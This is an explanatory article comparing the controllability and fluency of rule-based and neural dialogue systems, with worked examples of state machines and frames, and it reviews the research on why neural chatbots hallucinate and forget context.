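# Controllability and Fluency in Rule-Based and Neural Dialogue Systems, with the Evidence on Hallucination and Context Forgetting

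## What are rule-based and neural dialogue systems, and what is the claimed trade-off?

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords in what the user typed and rephrasing the sentence as a question. Phone assistants, customer-service bots and today's chat assistants are also dialogue systems.

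In *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, Jurafsky and Martin (2020) sort dialogue systems by purpose. Task-oriented systems help users complete tasks, such as booking a flight. Chit-chat systems converse for the sake of conversation, mostly as entertainment. Many papers call them "open-domain" because users may bring up any topic. The purpose changes what counts as success. Developers can count how often a booking system booked the right flight, but they have no such test for chit-chat. In *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) warned that substitute measures such as conversation length may reflect how habit-forming a system is more than how good it is.

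Systems also differ in how people build them. In a rule-based system, developers specify what the program should do with each kind of input. Other systems learn from a large body of text, usually conversations between people. Some of these only select an existing human reply from a collection, while a neural response generator composes a new one. Either approach can in principle be used for tasks or chit-chat, and ELIZA was a chit-chat program made of rules. But rules long dominated commercial task-oriented work while much chit-chat research moved to neural networks, so a comparison of the two designs can easily become a comparison of task-oriented systems with chit-chat systems.

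### One message through both designs

Suppose a customer writes to a restaurant: "Can you move my table on Friday to eight?"

In a rule-based system, the message goes first to a language-understanding component, which turns free text into a few labelled values. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, this component identifies the domain (restaurants, not alarms or flights), the user's intent (change a booking) and the slots, which are the named pieces of information the task needs (here, date = Friday and new time = 8 p.m.). Developers can do this with handwritten patterns. A pattern for setting an alarm might match "wake me", "set the alarm" and "get me up". Most systems now use a trained classifier for this step, so "rule-based" refers to the steps after it.

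The values go to the dialogue manager, the component that tracks the conversation and selects the system's next action. It keeps a dialogue state, an explicit record of what the user has asked for and what the user and system have settled so far. In a restaurant search that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the state after the user's first message holds only price = cheap. The user's next message adds food = Thai and area = centre. When the user then asks where the restaurant is, all three values stay and a request for the address is added.

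The only empty slot for the customer's Friday table is the name on the booking, so the dialogue manager's rule is to ask for it. Early commercial systems did little more than ask questions until every slot was full, query the database, and report the result. A developer can add rules for when the system is unsure it has understood. At low confidence, the system asks the customer to repeat the request. At somewhat higher confidence, it asks "Is that correct?", and at higher confidence still, it only mentions the new time in passing. A state machine is a dialogue manager that does all this using a finite list of states and handwritten rules for moving between them.

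The last part is the reply template, a sentence that a developer wrote in advance with blanks in it, such as "Your table on DATE is now at TIME." The program fills the blanks from the state and the database. The reply can still be wrong. Jurafsky and Martin describe a system that records 11:30 when the user asked for 10:30, and a template would repeat that error. But the system will not offer the customer a seat on the terrace unless a developer has written a template for that offer.

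A neural response generator does without this chain of parts. The software joins all the turns so far (a turn is one message by one speaker) into one long text, and a language model continues it one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) wrote out the probability of a reply in *DialoGPT*, their paper on a model that Microsoft trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. Let S be the conversation so far, with tokens x₁ to x_m, and let T be the reply, with tokens x_{m+1} to x_N. Then

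$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token given everything before it, including the part of the reply that the model has already produced. As a made-up example, suppose the reply so far is "Your table is now at". The model might give "eight" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over "seven", "nine" and thousands of other tokens. If each token in a five-token reply had a probability of 0.9, the whole reply would have a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. In training, developers adjust the model's parameters to raise this product for replies that people wrote. *On Task-Level Dialogue Composition of Generative Transformer Model* (2020) uses the same product for the assistant's side of task-oriented dialogues, so the design isn't limited to chit-chat.

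A neural system can search for roughly the most likely continuation, or it can draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), the paper on Facebook's BlenderBot, describes how the first method tends to produce stock phrases, in the extreme "I don't know", while random draws bring more variety but a greater risk of nonsense.

The formula has no term for whether a table is free at eight, so someone has to put that fact in the input text for it to guide the reply reliably. The booking changes only if developers connect the model's output to the booking database.

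The plain neural design also keeps no dialogue state. It relies instead on the text of the conversation, which the software has to supply again at every turn. *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026) calculates how much computation this takes. If each exchange adds L tokens, the input at turn t is tL tokens long. The computation for attention, the mechanism by which the model relates tokens to one another, grows with the square of that length, so the total over T turns grows as T³L². Doubling the number of turns requires about eight times as much computation, before any saving from storing earlier computations. This is one reason to cap the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can take as input at once. BlenderBot's cap was 128 tokens of history, perhaps a hundred words of English.

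### Hallucination and context forgetting

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. In a dialogue, the source is the conversation so far, any knowledge the developers supply, or both. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In one of their examples, the input lists the Pickwick Hotel as moderately priced and the output puts it in a high price range. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts, as when the output places the same hotel in San Diego. For the Friday table, "I've moved you to nine" would be intrinsic, and "parking is free after six" would be extrinsic if the input had no parking information.

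An extrinsic hallucination, such as the claim that parking is free, can be true, so Ji and colleagues separate faithfulness (every claim has support in the source) from factuality (the claims are true of the world). Conversely, the template's reply repeating a misheard 11:30 is faithful to its source but false. Later usage is looser. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the intrinsic and extrinsic categories, but its example of an intrinsic hallucination is a model naming Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, which contradicts common knowledge as much as any document. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless we know what the annotators checked the replies against. Ji and colleagues also observe that researchers tolerate more hallucination in dialogue than in summarisation, because a chatbot also has to be engaging.

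Context forgetting is a failure to use something from earlier in the same conversation, whatever the cause. BlenderBot's developers describe a case where a user tells the bot about a dog and the bot later asks what pets they have. Two faults can produce that question. The sentence about the dog may have fallen outside the model's 128-token window, so the model never received it. Or the model received the sentence but failed to draw the obvious conclusion from it. The user cannot tell which fault occurred, but a larger window helps only with the first.

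### The trade-off as stated in 2021

Finch, Finch and colleagues (2021) criticised both designs in *An Approach to Inference-Driven Dialogue Management within a Social Chatbot*. They wrote that neural chat models often hallucinate incorrect information or seem to forget the conversation context, and that users of longer chats grow frustrated with a partner that contradicts itself. The models also give developers "little control in terms of conversation content, flow or style", so faults are hard to correct and particular behaviour is impossible to guarantee. Finch and colleagues considered this unacceptable in a production system.

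The claimed strengths and weaknesses of rule-based managers are the reverse. They understand a narrower range of language, but developers control far more of the conversation, and a well-designed one has no trouble with forgetting or hallucination. However, a developer must handcraft a rule for each conversation state the system is to handle, so the system is rigid and cannot handle anything the developer did not foresee.

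These claims come from the background section of a paper proposing its own remedy, a chatbot that works by logical inference, rather than from an experiment. Marek's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Dialogue Management for Conversational AI*, draws much the same contrast. It describes rules as predictable but inflexible and dependent on experts to write them, and neural generators as flexible but unpredictable and hard to control. Marek was also proposing a hybrid, and so had some reason to emphasize the differences between the pure designs. But the criticism draws on practical experience, since Marek's work grew out of Alquist, a chatbot that thousands of people used through Amazon's Alexa. Finch and colleagues also noted that recent entrants in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for university chatbots, had relied on rule-based dialogue management.

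BlenderBot, one of the neural chatbots that Finch and colleagues had in view, is a good test of the charge because its developers, Roller and colleagues, listed its faults. Raters who compared its conversations with conversations between people found the bot more engaging 49% of the time, which is close to a tie. The developers did not believe this result, because the test conversations ran to only 14 turns, opened with "Hi!" and stayed on shallow topics. Factual errors and contradictions were relatively rare in those chats, but the developers could easily get the model to make factual errors when they tried. The bot also kept no memory of earlier conversations. Roller and colleagues used "goldfish memory" to describe the general practice of cutting the conversation history to a few turns.

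The claim that neural chatbots "often" forget context was perhaps too strong for small talk but about right for deeper conversations. It described the chatbots of 2020 and 2021 and does not automatically apply to later models. Context windows are no longer so narrow, and conversations easily pass 100,000 tokens in *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark in which models build web pages over a series of requests. *FronTalk* still found forgetting in most models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which otherwise coped fairly well with long inputs.

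### What "control" and "fluency" each cover

Part of the difficulty with the claim is that both of its headline words stand for several things.

Control can mean limiting content, guaranteeing a step or repairing an error. A restaurant may want its bot never to quote a price that isn't on the menu, and always to read the new time back before it changes a booking. If the bot has been giving out the wrong closing time, a developer wants to fix that answer without changing the others. A system may offer one of these kinds of control without the rest. A filter that blocks every reply with an unlisted price limits content but doesn't guarantee a step. Program code that leaves the booking untouched until the customer presses "confirm" guarantees a step, whatever produces the sentences around it. Rule-based and neural systems differ most plainly in repair. Developers can fix a wrong template by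 editing one line, but a trained model has no such line, so they have to retrain it, change its input or intercept its output.

"Fluency" also has several meanings. In the narrow sense it means natural wording, but people also use it for relevance, whether the reply fits what the user just said, and for the range of inputs that a system can handle. Zhang and colleagues had judges rate relevance, informativeness and human-likeness separately. This separation is useful because "I don't know" is natural English and fits almost any question, but tells the user nothing. Roller and colleagues give an example of text in which each sentence reads well, but one has Arsenal winning the premiership for the first time and a later one has them winning it again.

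Whether there is a trade-off depends on what control and fluency mean. If control means limiting content and fluency means natural wording, the two hardly conflict in a narrow domain, since a person can write a template that reads well and states only what is in the database. A neural network can also write the template. Jurafsky and Martin describe generators that produce a sentence with placeholders, such as "[name] has decent service", and a program then inserts the restaurant's name. This prevents the model from inventing the name, though it could still make errors in the surrounding words.

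Wording replies so that they fit the earlier turns is a little harder. Jurafsky and Martin cite the example of a caller who answers "No" to an offer and hears "What's next?", which sounds as if nobody listened. "Okay, what's next?" fixes this, but a designer has to think of adding the "Okay".

The goals that conflict most are fixing every reply in advance and handling a wide range of inputs. A customer who wants to move a restaurant booking might write "The babysitter's late, could we come at eight instead?", which doesn't mention a table, a booking or a move. Jurafsky and Martin say handwritten rules have high precision, meaning that their matches are usually correct, but poor recall, meaning that they miss many ways of saying the same thing. Each missed phrasing needs another rule or a better classifier, and each new kind of request needs a new path through the dialogue. Guaranteeing a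 single step takes much less work. If the restaurant requires only that the customer confirm the new time before the booking changes, one check in the booking software is enough, and the customer can ask in any words the model can interpret.

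## Why are state-machine dialogue managers controllable but rigid?

To build a state machine, developers list every situation the dialogue can be in and every way it can move from one to another. The system is controllable because they can check everything on that list in advance, but rigid because it can do nothing that isn't on the list.

Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, give a formal definition. CLARITY is a medical assistant that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends a specialist. A state machine controls the stages of the consultation, and a language model writes many of the replies. Without a few extras, the machine is

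$$M = (Q, W, \Omega, \delta, \lambda, q_0, F)$$

Q is a finite set of states, W is the set of messages a user might send, and Ω is the set of replies. Given a state and a message, the transition function δ gives the next state and the output function λ gives the reply. The dialogue begins in the start state q₀ and ends when it reaches any final state in F.

Users can type anything, so W is infinite and developers cannot write δ as a table with one row per message. Instead, they write a list of transitions, each with a source state, a condition on the message, and a target state. The condition can be a keyword pattern or a trained classifier.

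Suppose a restaurant needs only a date and a time to take a booking. Its bot starts in the state *ask-date*, where it asks "Which day would you like?", and the only final state is *booked*.

| State | If the message | Next state | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask-date | names a day | ask-time | "What time on DATE?" |
| ask-date | does anything else | ask-date | "Sorry, which day was that?" |
| ask-time | names a time | confirm | "A table on DATE at TIME. Is that right?" |
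| ask-time | does anything else | ask-time | "Sorry, what time was that?" |
| confirm | means yes | booked | "Your table is booked for DATE at TIME." |
| confirm | means no | ask-date | "Let's start again. Which day would you like?" |
| confirm | does anything else | confirm | "Sorry, was that a yes or a no?" |

A customer asks for a table on Friday. The message names a day, so the bot moves to the *ask-time* state and asks what time. The customer answers "whenever the kitchen opens", which contains no time, so the bot stays in that state and asks again. "Seven, then" moves the bot to *confirm*. The customer replies "Yes, and could we sit outside?" The bot books the table because the reply means yes, but does nothing about the request to sit outside.

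The four states alone cannot store the word "Friday" either. If the restaurant takes bookings 60 days ahead at ten starting times, a machine with no other memory needs 600 versions of *confirm*. Developers avoid this by keeping a table of variables beside the machine. *Emora STDM* (Finch and Choi, 2020) describes a toolkit that works this way. When a pattern finds a film title in the user's message, the software stores it in a table for the rest of the conversation, so later replies can use it.

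### Where the control comes from

The restaurant's bot has seven transitions with one reply each, plus the opening question, so it can produce only eight sentences, apart from the values in the blanks. The owner can read all of them before any customer does. This control depends on λ using only templates. In CLARITY, some states pass the reply to a language model, so Ω is the set of all possible texts, which is too large for anyone to read through.

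The owner can also check a promise such as "no booking without confirmation" for every conversation at once, by deleting *confirm* from the machine and looking for another route from *ask-date* to *booked*. There is none, so no customer can skip the confirmation, whatever they type. Testing a thousand sample conversations would not give the same certainty. Shaposhnikov and colleagues store their machine as a graph partly to allow semi-automatic checks of this sort, which look for unreachable states, redundant loops and transitions whose conditions conflict.

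Transitions can easily conflict. If one requires the word "yes" and another the word "no", the reply "Yes, no problem" satisfies both. Finch and Choi let developers give each transition a priority to settle these conflicts. Their toolkit also checks for some programming errors before the bot talks to anyone, such as a rule that refers to an undefined variable.

When something goes wrong, a developer can usually trace it to one rule. Suppose a customer answers "yep" and the bot apologises. The developer can see from the record that the bot was in *confirm* and that "yep" failed the test for yes, so they add the word to that test and leave the other rules alone. Finch and Choi's toolkit automatically logs every message that matches no condition, which gives developers a list of phrases they missed. However, this log omits messages that match the wrong condition, because the software counts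 any match as a success.

### Counting the states

A booking form might have five slots: date, time, number of guests, name and phone number. If the bot asks for them one at a time in a fixed order, six states are enough, one for each number of filled slots from zero to five. Jurafsky and Martin call such designs "system-initiative" and note that it is frustrating to use a system that allows nothing else until the user has answered its question.

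If customers may give the details in any order, the bot has to track which slots are full. Each of the five slots is either empty or filled, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Customers can fill the slots one at a time in 5! = 120 different orders, but these all pass through the same 32 states if the developer merges routes that have filled the same slots. A developer who instead draws a branching tree, with a new box for every history, needs 326 boxes (1 + 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120). If the bot also has to read values back to the customer one by one, each slot can be empty, filled or confirmed, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states.

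The developer also has to write the transitions between states. In the 32-state machine, 80 transitions fill exactly one slot. But a customer may write "Friday at eight for four", which fills three. Handling messages that fill any number of slots takes 211 transitions. Each of the five slots is either already full, filled by this message or still empty, which gives 243 cases, and in 32 of them the message fills nothing. A sixth slot raises the number of transitions to 665.

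Corrections require more transitions. "Sorry, I meant Saturday" changes the date and, if the customer had already confirmed it, makes it unconfirmed again. This can happen in the 162 of 243 states where the date isn't empty. Five slots therefore need 810 transitions for corrections, even if customers correct only one slot at a time.

Digressions also require extra states. Suppose the customer asks about parking halfway through the booking, and the bot needs to ask how many cars are coming before it resumes. A plain state machine's only record of where it left off is its current state, so it needs a separate copy of the parking exchange for every state it might have to return to. Ten such topics could add 2,430 states.

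In *Emora*, Finch, Finch and colleagues (2020) describe meeting this problem while building a social chatbot of that name at Emory University. Users can ask for a new topic at almost any moment, so a plain state machine needs a separate transition from each state to each topic. The team added a global transition table, which lists topics the bot can jump to from any state. They also added a stack that stores interrupted states so that the bot can return to them, starting with the most recent. In their example, a conversation about Covid-19 turns to the user's experience of remote learning. The software puts the Covid-19 state on the stack and returns to it when the subtopic ends. One transition rule now replaces hundreds, but the system is no longer strictly a finite state machine, because a stack has no fixed size.

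### Pattern matching, frames and rule languages

Most rule-based designs attach each rule to a keyword or a slot, so the rule applies regardless of the rest of the conversation. A restaurant booking system built this way doesn't need 243 separately drawn states.

ELIZA, the oldest of these designs, used almost no conversation states. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, describes rules that break up a sentence when it contains a keyword, and further rules that reassemble the pieces into a reply. One rule looks for any sentence with "you" followed later by a final "me", and puts the words between them into "What makes you think I … you". "You hate me" becomes "What makes you think I hate you". Keywords have ranks, so given "I know everybody laughed at me", the program responds to "everybody" (rank 5) rather than "I" (rank 0) and asks who in particular the user is thinking of. If no keyword appears,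 it replies with something like "Please go on". When "my" is the top keyword, the program also stores a reworded version of the sentence in a small memory, which it may use later when nothing else matches.

With these rules, users could say anything in any order and still receive a reply. But ELIZA had no task to complete, and its rules worked on words without regard to their meaning. The "you … me" rule would turn a customer's "Can you seat me?" into "What makes you think I seat you?" According to Jurafsky and Martin, the therapist's role helped because a therapist who says "Tell me about boats" seems to have a reason for asking, so users did not conclude that the program knew nothing about boats.

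GUS, a travel-planning system from 1977, used frames. A frame is a form in which each slot has a type, such as city or date, and a question for filling it. GUS fills every slot for which the message supplies a value, then asks about one that is still empty. A caller who asks for a one-way flight from San Francisco to Denver after five on Tuesday fills several slots at once, and the system skips those questions. This rule replaces all 211 transitions of the five-slot machine. It also handles replies that answer a different question from the one asked. In a transcript that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, GUS asks what time the client wants to leave, the client says "I must be in San Diego before 10 am", and GUS offers a flight that arrives at 9.15.

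Frames largely solved the problem of order, and they dominated industrial dialogue systems for over 30 years. But they can't handle anything the designers left off the form, and they are of little use for chit-chat, where there is no form to complete. Even inside the domain, people often answer by implication. Jurafsky and Martin quote a call in which a human travel agent asks what day in May the client wants to travel, and the client mentions a meeting from the 12th to the 15th. A program searching that answer for a departure date would find two dates, both wrong, because the client ends up flying out the night before the meeting. Later the client asks what weekday the 15th is and, on hearing that it's a Friday, considers staying until Sunday. The agent has to answer the side question, notice a change of plan that the client never quite states, and go back to searching for a different return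 flight.

ChatScript, a rule language that Bruce Wilcox released in 2011, suits open conversation better. Developers group rules into topics and write three kinds: things the bot may say when it has the initiative, replies to a user's answer to the bot's last remark, and replies to anything else the user brings up. Variables can last from one conversation to the next. Patterns can refer to concepts, which are word lists such as all known fruits, and about 2,000 of these come with the language. One line can therefore cover many phrasings. A pattern might require "what", "music", "you" and any word for liking, in any order, and reply "I prefer rock music". But "What do you like about music?" also contains all four, and gets the same answer. Finch and Choi, who were presenting a rival toolkit, object that such languages concentrate on shallow pairs of pattern and response, which makes complex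 interactions harder to write. The objection is fair when the right reply depends on several earlier turns.

Finch and Choi's remedy is to add rules that update the system's information whatever state the machine is in. In one example, a rule detects that the user has a pet and records it as something the user likes. That record triggers a second rule, which supplies the reply "I like … too!" with the pet filled in. Finch and Choi acknowledge that systems built only from such rules are slower to develop and less intuitive than state machines, so they recommend combining the two.

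All these designs reduce the number of rules needed for situations a developer has thought of, but none supplies a rule for any other situation.

### Do rule-based systems forget or hallucinate?

Finch and colleagues claimed in 2021 that rule-based systems have no trouble with forgetting or hallucination "if designed properly". This is about half right as a description of how the systems work, but the condition makes the claim hard to refute, since any failure can be blamed on bad design.

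A value in the variable table stays the same however long the conversation runs. If a customer tells a restaurant's bot "four guests" in the second turn, the table still holds four in the fiftieth. But if the bot has no slot for seating, it keeps no record of the customer's request to sit outside, and a customer who arrives to find a table indoors will reasonably say that the bot forgot. The owner can add a seating slot, but the bot will still lose other requests that have no slot, such as one for wheelchair access. Some systems also drop context deliberately. Emora keeps a counter for each interrupted state on its stack, and after a set number of turns the bot can no longer return to that state. This is a sensible choice, because people abandon old topics too.

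Misreading the user is the larger problem. One of Finch and Choi's patterns matches "I", then "watched" or "saw", then a film title, with any words in between. "I never saw Star Wars" fits this pattern, so the software stores *Star Wars* as the film the user saw. Trained classifiers make similar mistakes. The Emora team found that Amazon's classifier often mistook disagreement for a wish to change the subject, so they added a separate category for users who disagree but want to continue. Misreadings are hard to correct in speech. Jurafsky and Martin report that in one early phone system the speech recogniser got twice as many words wrong when users were correcting it as at other times, partly because annoyed people over-pronounce ("I said BAL-TI-MORE").

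CLARITY's state machine has an emergency state with fixed instructions, and a classifier decides when to enter it. On 682 test chats that doctors had labelled, the classifier caught 49% of the real emergencies. The developers chose this setting to keep false alarms below 2%, because every alert goes to an on-call doctor. All users also see a standard questionnaire about danger signs, which serves as a second check. Still, the classifier would have failed to trigger the emergency instructions in about half of the emergencies, even if every transition in the state machine were correct.

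As with the misheard 11:30, whether a misreading counts as a hallucination depends on whether annotators check the reply against the dialogue state or the conversation.

Stored content can also be false. A template that gives last year's closing time is wrong for every customer until someone edits it. In Finch and colleagues' 2021 system, each name in the knowledge base could stand for only one thing. If "Washington" meant the president, it could not also mean the city, and the team acknowledged needing a better method. Emora recognised names from an index of more than 3.7 million entries, some of them from a 2016 snapshot, and its developers had to keep adding new films and people. Its script also gave the bot a personality and personal experiences. The lines about experiences were false from the start because a program has had no such experiences. However, the developers wrote them on purpose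 and could keep them consistent.

A template system does not, however, generate a parking policy that nobody wrote. Its false statements come from a stored sentence, a stored fact or a misread message, and a developer can find out which.

It is harder to say how often rule-based systems go wrong in practice. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, by Gabriel, Liu and colleagues at Amazon, reports on the 2020 contest. Annotators judged an average of 9.5% of the five finalists' replies in the semifinals to be irrelevant or inappropriate. On a separate quality scale, the best bot had 17.1% of its turns in the two lowest classes, which cover failing to understand the user and giving incorrect information. Most of these bots mixed written rules with other methods, so not all the errors can be attributed to the rules, but the figures show that hand-written management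 did not guarantee conversations free of such errors.

### Why the Alexa Prize bots of 2020 still used rules

By 2020 purely neural chatbots such as BlenderBot had shown strong results, yet Gabriel and colleagues found that the component choosing what to say next in Alexa Prize socialbots was "rule-based in many cases". Emora, built on a state machine, won the competition's $500,000 first prize, as Voicebot reported in *Emory University Wins Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge*. Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal, which mixed scripted and neural dialogue, came second.

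Some of the reasons were practical. Amazon offered the teams a neural reply service, based first on GPT and then on GPT-2, but it wasn't ready when the contest began and many teams had already made other plans. The bots had to answer aloud and in real time, and Gabriel and colleagues judged that neural generators still had significant limitations in training and runtime performance. Amazon's researchers also found their GPT-based models very sensitive to speech recognition errors in the conversation history, and had to train them on simulated errors to make them more robust.

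Teams that tried neural generation had mixed results. Athena and DREAM reported no benefit, while Gunrock and Chirpy Cardinal built it into their systems throughout. Gabriel and colleagues thought teams had the most difficulty when they already had precise templates and added a neural model late. This seems plausible, because a team with a good scripted conversation about films has little to gain from a model that may interrupt it with something irrelevant. A team without such a script gains a reply to almost any input.

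The other reason was control. Finch and colleagues wrote in the Emora paper that data-driven models scale to almost any subject but are difficult to control, and they wanted a bot with a consistent personality. They also found handcrafted templates the most reliable way to produce natural-sounding replies, so in their experience using rules did not make the wording less natural. Amazon's own experiments support the concern about control. Its researchers gave a GPT-based model a plan for each reply, including what kind of sentence to produce and, where relevant, which fact to use. In the best version, the output matched the planned kind of sentence 80.6% of the time and correctly included the supplied fact 52.1% of the time. A template that a developer wrote for the purpose would do both every time, as long as the system chose the right one.

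Gabriel and colleagues expected neural methods to replace templates once they ran fast enough and could match the templates' precision. Speed and late delivery were problems in 2020, but the concern about control has lasted longer. In 2025, CLARITY's developers had a modern language model and still used a state machine to control when it could move from asking questions to suggesting a diagnosis.

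## Why do neural dialogue models hallucinate?

A neural chatbot may invent facts because of the conversations it learned from, the goal of its training, the way it builds a reply token by token, or the rewards that developers use in later training and testing. The evidence on training data comes from conversations, while most of the evidence on rewards comes from quiz questions, which are easier to mark.

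### Training data

A model that imitates people will also imitate their habit of adding things that aren't in the source. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) measured how common this habit was in the data then used to train chatbots. Its main dataset was Wizard of Wikipedia, which consists of conversations between paid participants. In each conversation, one person, the "wizard", saw a short Wikipedia passage and had to use it when replying to a curious partner.

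Two linguists judged 200 of the wizards' replies and found that 19.7% had no support in the passage and 42.3% mixed supported and unsupported material, a total of 62%. Four crowd workers then labelled 4,000 replies and put the total at 74.4%. On two similar datasets, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, the linguists' totals were 66.5% and 63.9%.

These figures, including the 62%, sound worse than they are because they measure how many replies were unfaithful to the passage, not how many were false. Dziri and colleagues counted anything that a reader could not verify from the passage as a hallucination, even if it was true, including opinions, feelings and personal experiences. For example, one wizard, whose passage was about time-travel stories, told a fan of the genre that the wizard's own favourite was a Harry Potter book. About half of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia were ordinary personal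 remarks of this kind.

However, a program can learn true remarks from people that are false when it makes them. For example, GPT-2, a general language model that the team trained on these conversations, told a user, "I've been doing the art of photography for over 15 years now".

The team also trained DoHA and CTRL. DoHA processes the passage and the conversation separately. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 whose input includes control tokens, which are labels for the kind of reply the model should write. The same linguists judged 200 replies from each model.

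| Replies written by | Unsupported, wholly or partly | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

The remaining replies were vague, such as "Sounds good". GPT-2's rate was 19 percentage points above the human rate, so imitation of the data can't be the whole explanation. DoHA's gap is small enough to be chance in samples of 200, although DoHA also exceeded the human rate on the other two datasets. The comparison is a little uneven because the human replies came from each dataset's training split and the models' replies came from its test split.

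CTRL's result needs careful interpretation. An uncooperative reply is supported by the passage but fails as conversation. In one example from the human data, someone says they can't find a job, mentions going back to school to become a counsellor, and asks what the wizard does, and the wizard answers with a definition of marketing. Most of CTRL's uncooperative replies copied much or all of the passage without fitting it to the conversation.

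CTRL's rate of unsupported replies was 45 points lower than GPT-2's. But uncooperative replies rose by 38 points, while replies that were both supported and cooperative rose by only 8 and stayed below the human level. Most of CTRL's gain in faithfulness therefore came with a loss of conversational quality. The tradeoff was worse on the other two datasets, where CTRL hallucinated about as often as people did and still gave uncooperative replies 17.0% and 20.7% of the time.

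Dziri and colleagues suggested several reasons why models might produce more hallucinations than their training data contains: the training objective, exposure bias, random sampling, and biases from the internet text used in pretraining. They did not test these hypotheses.

### The training objective

To raise the probability of the replies that people wrote, developers minimise the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose that 60% of the human replies in some situation add a personal opinion and 40% keep to the passage. If the model adds an opinion with probability *q*, its average loss is

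$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when *q* = 0.6. A model that almost never added opinions, with *q* = 0.01, would have a loss of about 2.77. Training therefore pushes the model to produce unsupported replies as often as they appear in the data. The loss also grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to a human reply approaches zero, so even a few bad examples can have a large influence. Dziri and colleagues worried that this makes models unstable when the data are noisy.

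Cleaning the training data would help but would not be enough to prevent hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from OpenAI, proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can learn to produce falsehoods even from text that contains none. They defined a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so a remark about a favourite book would not count.

Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Take a mixture of true statements, drawn in the way the training text was, and an equal share of random plausible falsehoods. A language model can sort these by calling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above a cut-off of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Let |V| be the number of valid statements. Then

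$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes a falsehood, and err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of real text those statements make up.

The model can sort statements wrongly in two ways. A falsehood above the cut-off adds 1/(2|E|) to the sorting error but more than 1/|E| to the probability of writing a falsehood, which explains the factor of 2. A true statement below the cut-off gets too little probability, but a calibrated model must still give the right total probability to everything below the cut-off. True statements there account for little of this total, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

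If a person's birthday isn't in the training text, for example, no pattern helps the model tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are from the facts that appear exactly once. They use a method of Alan Turing's, in which the share of items seen only once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

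The exact theorem subtracts correction terms from that 20%. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the corrections are larger than 20%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum error rate.

The birthday result assumes that the training text has no errors, that the facts follow no pattern, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Errors in real text should only make hallucination worse, since a model can copy them. The result also assumes that the model is calibrated, and this assumption limits it most. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but the bound does not apply to it because it is badly calibrated. Pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict large amounts of text, tends to produce calibrated models. Later training can change this,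 so Kalai and colleagues consider hallucination inevitable only for models that have had no later training.

Rare facts also don't explain every error. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of this work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that models have often invented book and article references, even though real references usually appear in many places. They suggest that neural networks may store such details less reliably than databases do.

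### Word-by-word generation

In training, a model predicts each token of a reply from the preceding words a person wrote, but in use it predicts from its own preceding words, which may be wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot has moved a booking to eight but writes "Your table is now at nine". It may then warn the customer that the kitchen closes at half past nine, because that fits what it has just written.

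If each token independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token reply would be entirely correct only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors are not independent, because a model can refer back to its earlier text, and that error rates sometimes fall later in a sequence. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that a model trained only on correct text never learns to recover from a mistake. According to the literature review in *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026), Wang and Sennrich linked this problem, known as exposure bias, to hallucination in machine translation in 2020, but Schmidt had questioned its size in open-ended text in 2019.

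There is now better evidence that false claims come in runs. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from models of different sizes. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion. The effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, so differences in topic difficulty don't fully explain it.

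Larger models make fewer unsupported claims. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is therefore misleading, although an unsupported claim from a larger model does raise the risk of another by a greater proportion.

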